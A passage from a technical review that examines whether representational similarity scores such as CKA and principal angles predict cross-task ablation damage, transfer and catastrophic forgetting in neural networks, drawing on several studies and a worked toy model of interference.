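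Overlap did not always match faithfulness. Some pairs of circuits shared few edges but still supported each other's tasks, probably because a few shared edges carried much of the signal. Suppose the circuits for tasks A and B have 100 edges each and share five. Their overlap is 5/195, or about 0.03, but if those five edges carry most of the signal for A, B's circuit will restore most of A's performance. Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap need not mean that two mechanisms are independent.

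Whether one task's circuit can perform another task also depends on the circuit's size. In one model, the circuit for spelling out an expression could also do arithmetic reasonably well when it contained the top 2.5% of edges. The effect was weaker when Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuit that preserved 85% of a task's own behaviour, so the larger circuit probably included edges that spelling out does not need.

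Faithfulness tests whether B's circuit is enough to perform A, while cross-task ablation tests whether A needs it. If A needs two edges and B's circuit contains only one of them, B's circuit alone cannot perform A, but removing it destroys A. Low faithfulness between linguistic and arithmetic circuits therefore doesn't guarantee that removing one would leave the other intact. Han and colleagues provide that evidence for language. When they removed language neurons, the other domains lost less than 0.5% of their accuracy.

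### Angles between subspaces

The closest existing test of a geometric score against cross-ablation within one network uses the principal angle rather than CKA or CCA. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 18,000 images of black and white dots to 12 vision networks trained on natural images. In each network, they found the directions along which activity varies with the number of dots and those along which it varies with the proportion of white dots. They then measured the principal angle between the two sets, which is 0° if they share a direction and 90° if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other.

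They then removed the proportion directions and measured how much worse a linear decoder became at estimating the number of dots. They also removed the number directions and measured the effect on estimates of proportion. They kept the decoder fixed and the mean activation unchanged, and removed a random set of the same number of directions as a control. To test whether the angle between the two sets of directions mattered, they edited the networks' activations to widen or narrow it by up to 15°, while keeping the overlap between responses to different images nearly constant. Wider angles reduced the damage and narrower ones increased it. These edits had little effect on how accurately a newly trained decoder could read the two quantities, so decoding accuracy did not reveal that the dependence between them had changed.

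Part of this result follows from geometry. Suppose the decoder's weights point along a single number direction, and the researcher removes a single proportion direction at an angle θ to it. By the formula at the start of this section, the damage is proportional to cos²θ, so it is 25% of its maximum at 60°, about 7% at 75° and zero at 90°. Real decoders need not point exactly along the number direction, so the experiment could have come out differently. The experiment also measured damage to a decoder that the researchers had trained, rather than to the network's own output. Nobody had trained the networks to report either quantity.

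With one direction per quantity, cos²θ equals feature-space overlap, so the experiment gives that measure some indirect support. It could not have tested CKA. Both quantities come from the same images and activations, so CKA between them would be 1 at any angle. Averaging the activations at each level of a quantity would not help, because number has 30 levels and proportion has seven, and there is no reason to pair a level of one with a level of the other.

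### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares CKA, SVCCA or PWCCA scores between two tasks with the damage from cross-task ablation in the same network. No published study seems to, although the methods for doing so already exist.

The tasks need to share inputs so that the rows can be paired. The arithmetic tasks of Kisako and colleagues do this in a language model by using the same expression, such as 2 * 1 + 3, after an instruction to calculate it, spell it out or name the part to calculate first. Twelve such instructions would give 66 pairs of tasks. Two of the twelve should be rewordings of the same instruction, to check that the method finds nearly complete overlap between them. The 46 tasks of Han and colleagues would give 1,035 pairs, but their inputs differ, so only a measure that doesn't need paired rows, such as feature-space overlap, would apply. A second version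 of the test could use small networks trained from several random seeds on one set of stimuli with different cues.

The researcher should fix the layers in advance, perhaps a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, and compute each score at the layer being ablated. At each layer, the researcher would use half of the inputs to choose what to remove for each task and the other half to measure the damage. Units and directions need separate tests because they can give different results. A fixed number of units may include some that the task does not need, as the oversized spelling circuit suggests, so it would be better to remove the smallest set that halves the task's accuracy above chance.

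Each ablation needs many matched random ablations, with the same number of units from the same layer. These units should also have similar variance on the task under test, because the damage from removing a unit grows with its variance, and quiet units would make too weak a control. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop on A after removing B's units, as before, and $\Delta_A^{\mathrm{rand}(B)}$ is the average drop after the random removals matched to B's units, the relative damage is

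$$R_{A\leftarrow B}=\frac{\Delta_A^B-\Delta_A^{\mathrm{rand}(B)}}{\Delta_A^A-\Delta_A^{\mathrm{rand}(A)}}.$$

Suppose task A loses 40 points when its own units are removed, 22 when task B's are removed, and 4 when either random set is removed. The relative damage is (22 − 4)/(40 − 4), or 0.5. A value near 0 means B's units matter no more to A than random ones, and a value near 1 means they matter as much as A's own. Tasks with a denominator close to zero have to be left out, as with the neuron-level circuit whose removal made no difference.

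The damage scores $R_{A\leftarrow B}$ and $R_{B\leftarrow A}$ can differ, while CKA and SVCCA give one number per pair of tasks. The researcher could compare CKA and SVCCA with the average of the two damage scores, and compare PWCCA, which also depends on direction, with each score separately. Almost any ablation will harm some tasks, and ablating some sets of units will harm almost every task. Subtracting the average damage to each task, and the average damage caused by ablating its units, would leave the damage specific to the pair.

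The main result would be the rank correlation between score and damage across pairs, calculated separately for each layer. Pooling the layers could produce a high correlation just because both quantities change with depth. If the 66 pairs were independent, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.12, so a correlation of 0.2 would be inconclusive but one of 0.6 would not. However, each task appears in 11 pairs, so a significance test should shuffle whole tasks instead of individual pairs.

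A useful score must predict ablation damage better than the plain similarity of the prompts does. Feature-space overlap and circuit overlap should be tested the same way, because they may predict the damage better than CKA. The researcher should also measure how much each ablation lowers probe accuracy, to see whether the scores again follow decodability more closely than performance. The cross-task damage matrices of the six models in Han and colleagues' study agreed with one another at a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.59, which can serve as an upper reference point. A score that reached about 0.59 within one model would predict cross-task damage about as well as measurements from a different model do.

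## Tests against transfer and interference

Several studies have compared similarity scores with what happens when a network trains on more than one task. Most test whether similarity between two tasks predicts transfer, and they measure that similarity between separate networks that each learned one task. Fewer examine interference, and those mostly measure overlap between gradients or circuits instead of using CKA or canonical correlation scores.

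### New cities on a learned map

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, by Core Francisco Park, is the most direct test of whether CKA predicts transfer. Park trained small Transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities placed on a flat map. Each city has a random identification number that gives no clue to its location. Seven tasks ask for the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction, the perimeter of a polygon, whether a city lies inside a polygon, and whether two line segments cross. The networks see only short strings of text, each containing a question and its answer, and must infer the map from these.

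Park first trained a separate network on each task and compared the networks with linear CKA. Each row of an activation matrix was a city, with activations taken at the last digit of the city's number and the punctuation mark after it. Every task uses the same cities, so the rows are paired across networks. With about 4,500 cities and 256 activation values for each, the chance level of CKA is below 0.06, so small-sample bias is not a concern.

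The network trained only on line crossings failed to learn its task. A linear probe could recover the city coordinates almost perfectly from each of the other six, but those networks arranged the cities in different ways. The distance network formed thread-like shapes, while others formed flat sheets or regional clusters. CKA between single-task networks fell as low as 0.48, and the distance network had consistently lower scores with the others in all four layers that Park examined. Park calls a task divergent when its network has low CKA with the rest. Since all six networks contained the coordinates, the differences in CKA reflected how the networks arranged the cities.

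The transfer test used a different network, trained on all seven tasks. Park invented 100 new cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis, and fine-tuned copies of the network, each on Atlantis questions from one task. Park then tested each copy on Atlantis questions from the other tasks. The fine-tuning data also included 20,000 rows of the original data to limit forgetting, and a few hundred rows from each task without Atlantis. The network already knew how to do every task, so the test measured the transfer of knowledge about where the new cities are.

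For tasks with numerical answers, Park scored the improvement as

$$\frac{\log(e_{\text{before}}/e_{\text{after}})}{\log(e_{\text{before}}/e_{\text{ordinary}})},$$

where $e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{after}}$ are the errors on Atlantis questions before and after fine-tuning, and $e_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the original network's error on ordinary cities. If the error falls from 1,000 to 100 and the error on ordinary cities is 10, the improvement is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the network handles Atlantis as well as it handles the rest of the world.

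Fine-tuning on one task helped another task more when the two single-task networks had a higher CKA. Park describes the relation as weak and stresses that it is a correlation, without claiming that raising the CKA between single-task networks would improve generalisation. CKA is also symmetric, so it cannot explain why learning about Atlantis through distances and applying that knowledge to angles might work better or worse than the reverse.

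Park then fine-tuned the seven-task network on each of the 21 pairs of tasks, mixing the data so that neither task came first. The expected improvement on any task was the larger of the two improvements from fine-tuning on each task alone. For example, if angle questions alone improved compass directions by 0.8 and area questions alone improved them by 0.3, the pair should improve them by 0.8. Pairs that included the distance task fell short of this, and every case of marked degradation involved distance. Adding distance data therefore made the network worse on other tasks than leaving it out.

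Park trained a probe to read coordinates from the activations for ordinary cities and then applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors were almost ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distance questions. A network trained on Atlantis from the start represented the new cities as accurately as any others, so their position in the ocean was not the cause. The harm also persisted in a network with about four times as many parameters. Park hypothesizes that training on distances causes the harm by storing the new cities along directions that the other tasks do not use.

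This result is only one data point for the claim that low CKA predicts harm. Distance was the only divergent task that a network could learn when trained on it alone, so some other peculiarity of that task could explain the damage. The case would be much stronger if several divergent tasks caused the same kind of harm.

### Choosing which task to learn from

Researchers were predicting transfer from similarity before Park's experiment. Taskonomy, a computer vision project, had mapped the relations between 26 visual tasks by adapting networks trained on one task to another and measuring the result, which requires a great deal of training. In *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, Dwivedi and Roig (2019) instead compared the existing networks, without those training runs.

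They showed the same 500 images to networks trained on 20 of the tasks, then compared each pair of networks using representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two networks' tables of distances between images. They expected networks for similar types of task, such as those about three-dimensional structure, to group together.

For 16 of 17 tasks, the network with the highest similarity score was among the five best for transfer. If each task had 19 candidates, a random pick would land in the top five for about four or five of the 17 tasks. The scores are informative, although a network in the top five can still transfer noticeably worse than the best one. Small networks trained on little data gave similar rankings to the full-size ones, so a researcher can train a small network on a new task and use it to choose a larger one.

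Dwivedi and Roig also tested a task from outside the Taskonomy collection, labelling every pixel of ordinary photographs by the object it belongs to. Taskonomy had a network for the same kind of labelling, trained on indoor scenes. That network had a lower similarity score than most of the networks for three-dimensional and object-related tasks, and it transferred correspondingly less well. Here the similarity score was a better guide to choosing a network than the name of its task. The experiment measured gains on the new task but not losses on the old ones.

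Zhang, Hayes and Kanan (2021), in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, measured gains and losses together, and used linear CKA for the forecast. They trained image classifiers on two collections at once, with shared layers and a separate output layer for each collection. The collections were CIFAR-100, MiniPlaces (photographs of scenes) and 100 classes from Tiny-ImageNet, all with equal numbers of classes and training images. They compared each jointly trained network with one trained on a single collection, image by image:

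$$\text{interference} = \frac{|C| - k}{|C|}, \qquad \text{transfer} = \frac{k'}{|W|}.$$

Here $C$ is the set of test images that the single-collection network classified correctly, $W$ is the set it got wrong, and $k$ and $k'$ are the numbers of images in $C$ and $W$, respectively, that the joint network got right. Suppose the single-collection network is right on 5,000 of 10,000 images, and the joint network is right on 4,500 of those and 1,000 of the others. Then interference is 10%, transfer is 20%, and the joint network's accuracy is 5 points higher.

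Transfer and interference often occurred together. Even the smallest networks, which lost accuracy from joint training, showed some transfer, and the largest, which gained accuracy, showed some interference. Both measures also include ordinary disagreement, because two networks trained on the same data from different random seeds will differ on some images.

To compute CKA, Zhang and colleagues ran 15,000 test images from all three collections through the two networks being compared, each trained on one collection. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.52. At all four network sizes, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet were the most similar pair, and CIFAR-100 and MiniPlaces were the least similar. At three of those sizes, however, the gap between the two less similar pairs was no larger than the variation between training runs.

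When both datasets had equal weight in training, the partner with the higher CKA always produced more transfer. When the researchers let these weights adjust during training, some small networks were exceptions. CKA was less useful for predicting interference. With equal weights, the more similar partner generally caused less interference. With adjusted weights, a similar partner interfered less with MiniPlaces, but a dissimilar one interfered less with Tiny-ImageNet.

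Three collections allow only three comparisons between a more and a less similar partner. If similarity had nothing to do with transfer, all three would still favour the more similar partner one time in eight. Repeating the experiment at four sizes makes each comparison more reliable but adds no new collections.

Zhang and colleagues also tried forecasting the results of joint training by pretraining a network on one collection and fine-tuning it on the other, which takes more compute. The amounts of transfer in the two settings correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, and the amounts of interference at 0.84 to 0.99. Net change in accuracy correlated much less well, at 0.03 to 0.74. Part of the agreement probably arises because each collection's difficulty affects both settings. Even so, a trial run of training is a better-tested guide than CKA in this study.

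Meng and colleagues found higher CKA between networks trained on mathematically related properties of permutations. They also ran transfer experiments, but treated transfer as a separate question. The clearest transfer was in a second set of tasks, on integers. A network first learned eight integer tasks, including naming the number after a given one. It then needed only 20 examples to reach 72% accuracy on a new task, naming the number before. Without the number-after task, accuracy was 17%, although dropping it also gave each remaining task more training.

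On permutations, where Meng and colleagues measured CKA, the transfer results depended heavily on the training settings. A network pretrained on 16 properties beat an untrained one on new properties by 11.7 percentage points with a learning rate of 0.00001, but by 3.0 points with a learning rate of 0.0003. The similarity between two existing networks does not depend on the learning rate chosen later, so a forecast of transfer needs to specify the training as well as the tasks.

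### Gradient overlap with conflicting signs

Interference has been harder to predict, and one study found correlations of opposite sign. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) examined networks fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, which restricts it to a few directions. Steele found the subspace spanned by each task's gradients during training and measured the smallest principal angle $\theta$ between the subspaces of two tasks.

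This measure is related to feature-space overlap, because tasks that use the same activation directions tend to have overlapping gradients. However, the smallest angle captures only the closest pair of directions, so it is zero whenever two subspaces share a direction, even if hardly any of the gradient lies along it.

Steele proposed that

$$\text{forgetting} = \alpha\,(1-\cos^2\theta) + \beta,$$

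with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to the data. The signs need care. Steele sometimes calls $1-\cos^2\theta$ the interference term, but it equals $\sin^2\theta$, which is 0 when the subspaces share a direction and 1 when they are at right angles. It measures separation. A positive $\alpha$ therefore means that tasks with less in common cause more forgetting, the reverse of what the gradient-step formula suggests.

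| Comparison | Correlation of forgetting with separation or angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tasks with controlled angles | 0.994 | More overlap, less forgetting |
| Pairs of image tasks | −0.507 | More overlap, more forgetting |
| Image tasks, layer by layer | 0.525 | More overlap, less forgetting |

For the image tasks, a vision transformer learned ten groups of ten CIFAR-100 classes, one group after another. Six of the seven layers that Steele analysed had positive correlations. Steele attributes the negative correlation between angle and forgetting across pairs to task difficulty, arguing that tasks with similar pretrained features have small angles and are also easier to transfer between, so they suffer less forgetting. But that would make the correlation across pairs positive, so the explanation fits the two positive rows and not the negative one.

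Steele's derivation does not settle the sign. A standard smoothness argument first limits the forgetting to at most

$$\|\nabla L_A\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\theta + \tfrac{M}{2}\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\nabla L_A$ is the gradient on the old task, $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $M$ limits the curvature of the loss. This expression shrinks as the angle grows. Steele then replaces it with one that grows with the angle, and says that the experiments determine the direction of the effect.

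The real-image correlations are also too uncertain to choose between the two directions. Steele had eight to ten task pairs, and notes that with eight pairs, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9. The tests at different layers are not independent, because they all use the same accuracy loss for each task pair. The angles between the image tasks also ranged only from 45° to 71°.

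Deliberately changing the angle would be more informative than correlating it with forgetting. Steele tried O-LoRA, which pushes the updates for a new task away from directions that earlier tasks used. Forgetting was 12.9% with this method and 13.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the average angle was about 60° in both cases, so the comparison provides little evidence about how changing the angle would affect forgetting.

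### Shared components and damage from fine-tuning

Evidence about components more consistently suggests interference. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets per task. They then tested whether fine-tuning on one task harmed another more when the two relied on the same components.

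To find a task's components, they made a corrupted version of each input by masking the words that carry the answer. They scored every edge, or connection, between two components by

$$S = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\left\langle \nabla_{a}\mathcal{L}(x),\; a(x)-a(x')\right\rangle\right|,$$

where $a(x)$ is the signal that the receiving component gets from the normal input, $a(x')$ is the signal when the sending component comes from the corrupted input, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's preference for the correct answer. The gradient says how much this preference would change for a small change in the signal, so the product estimates the effect of the corruption without running the model again for every edge. Li and colleagues kept the components connected by the 400 highest-scoring edges. Corrupting these edges did far more damage than corrupting the same number of random ones.

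Li and colleagues paired each dataset with four datasets from different kinds of task, which gave 24 pairs. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on the first task usually lowered its performance on the second. In the three larger models, performance fell more when the two tasks shared more components. Freezing the shared components and fine-tuning only the rest of the model on the first task recovered part of the lost performance on the second.

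The freezing experiment makes it less likely that overlap merely accompanies some other cause of interference. A control that froze an equal number of components outside the overlap would make it more convincing, because freezing any large part of a model limits how far fine-tuning can change it. Nearly every task may also need some of the shared components, as in the circuits that Li and Subramani studied. Freezing those components would protect most tasks, so the experiment would not show a link specific to the two tasks in each pair.

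The two tasks in each pair also required different kinds of answers, such as a sentiment label and a translated sentence. The results therefore show that overlap can occur alongside interference between dissimilar tasks, but they don't show what overlap does when the tasks require similar outputs.

The layers whose activations changed most during fine-tuning often did not contain the most important components. Direct comparisons of activations before and after training showed the greatest change in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Using a similarity score to locate the effect of fine-tuning could therefore lead researchers to layers that matter less for the task.

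### Why the same overlap can help or harm

A small calculation can explain why overlap alone does not determine interference. Suppose a layer's activations vary along the unit vector $u_A$ during task A and the unit vector $u_B$ during task B, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Both tasks use the same output unit, with weights $w$. Its response should have strength $t_A$ along $u_A$ on task A and strength $t_B$ along $u_B$ on task B.

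Training on A from zero weights gives $w = t_A u_A$. Before any training on B, the unit already responds to B's direction with strength $c\,t_A$, so its starting error on B is $t_B - c\,t_A$. Gradient descent on B changes the weights only along $u_B$, and continues until that error is gone. The response on task A then changes by

$$c\,(t_B - c\,t_A).$$

In this example, interference is the overlap between the directions times the starting error on B. The table shows the size of the resulting error on A when $t_A = 1$.

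| Output that task B needs | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.25$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.75$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A ($t_B = 1$) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| No response ($t_B = 0$) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Opposite to A ($t_B = -1$) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 2.00 |

When the tasks require the same output, forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, because learning an unrelated task doesn't alter the network's responses on the first task, and learning an identical task requires no change. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* reported a similar peak in image classifiers.

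Overlap affects the learning of task B differently. If B requires the same output as A, its starting error is $1 - c$, which falls as overlap increases. If B requires the opposite output, its starting error is $1 + c$, which rises. At $c = 0.75$, feature-space overlap is $c^2$, or 0.56, in all three rows, but B's starting error is 0.25 in the first row and 1.75 in the last.

CKA is even less informative here. If the same stimuli produce the same pattern of responses along $u_A$ under task A as along $u_B$ under task B, CKA is 1 in every cell of the table. It depends on neither the angle between the directions nor the outputs the tasks need.

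In this example the directions stay fixed while the weights that read them change. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analysed a model in which training also moves the directions. An input activates a list of features $f(x)$, each feature $i$ has a direction $\phi_i$ in the layer, and a readout $w$ turns the combined activity into an output. During training on task B, the average change in $\phi_i$ for one gradient step is

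$$-\eta\left(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\right)w.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma_j = w \cdot \phi_j$ is how strongly the readout relies on feature $j$, $\Sigma_{ij}$ measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ are active together in task B, and $\beta_i$ measures how well feature $i$ predicts the correct output for B. The sum is the network's current output when feature $i$ is active, and $\beta_i$ is what that output should be, so the bracketed term is the error.

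If task B never activates a feature, both terms are zero and the feature's direction does not change. A feature that both tasks use in the same way is also fairly safe, because the existing output is already close to what B needs. The worst case is a feature that B often activates together with other features the readout relies on, but that requires the opposite output in B. Whether a shared feature is preserved therefore depends on how the two tasks use it, as in the table.

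Masip and colleagues point out that weight decay can shrink even separate features, which the new task does not use, because nothing in the new training restores them. Shared features are also more exposed to interference in networks with several readouts. With one readout, a feature that is irrelevant to task B can avoid the readout's influence by lying at right angles to it. Each additional readout can remove one of the directions available to the feature.

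### Forecasts before training and measurements after it

Researchers can compute a similarity score between two single-task networks before training a joint network, so they can use it to forecast transfer or interference, but it does not measure functional overlap. A score computed within the joint network describes the tasks after training has already made their representations more or less similar.

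Joint training can raise CKA considerably. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, CKA was above 0.84 between all networks trained on different pairs of tasks, but as low as 0.48 between single-task networks. It also rose between networks with no task in common. The increase levelled off once networks had learned two or three tasks.

The same paper found that, within one network, changing the task name at the start of the question had a negligible effect on the activations for a city. The CKA score between any two tasks in such a network, including distance, would therefore probably be close to 1. Yet fine-tuning the seven-task network on distances disrupted how it stored the new cities. The low scores between single-task networks pointed to this risk, which a comparison inside the joint network would have missed.

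Park's explanation is that a network can use one shared map to answer questions without updating that map consistently when it learns something new. CKA compares activations, which reflect how the network uses the map, but gradients determine how training changes it. A high CKA between two tasks in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that further training on one will help the other or leave it unharmed.

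Zhang and colleagues also found that joint training increased similarity. CKA between the jointly trained and single-collection networks was above 0.6, compared with 0.37 to 0.52 between the single-collection networks themselves. The shared layers therefore retained something of what each collection would have produced alone. But the higher figure does not show that the collections were similar to begin with, so it does not explain why joint training worked.

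A low score after joint training is also ambiguous. The two tasks may have used different directions from the start, or they may have interfered strongly until training moved them apart. In the second case, interference would also be low in the finished network. A score from a single point in training cannot distinguish the two histories, which is a reason to record activations throughout training.

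When a network learns tasks one after another, researchers often compare its activations on task A before and after training on task B. This measures how much the representation of A has changed, but it can miss damage to performance on A. Masip and colleagues distinguish between a feature that becomes harder to read from the layer and a readout that no longer matches the feature's direction. If training on B rotates all of A's activations together but leaves the next layer's weights for A unchanged, those weights may fail on A even though linear CKA between the old and new activations is exactly 1.

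When training only rotates A's features, retraining the readout restores performance. If training makes A's features overlap with others, the readout gets a noisier signal, and later layers cannot fully undo the loss. Measuring feature-space overlap between the old and new activations would detect the rotation, and training a new probe would show whether the information is still there. Neither test alone distinguishes both kinds of damage from an unchanged representation.

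Before a second behaviour is trained into an existing network, the small calculation suggests running the network to measure how much the new task's activations overlap with the old task's in feature space, and how wrong the network's current outputs are on the new task. The product of these two quantities determines interference exactly only in the one-output example, where the directions stay fixed. Training a deep network also changes its features, so the initial overlap may be out of date after a few thousand steps, and both quantities need to be measured again during training.
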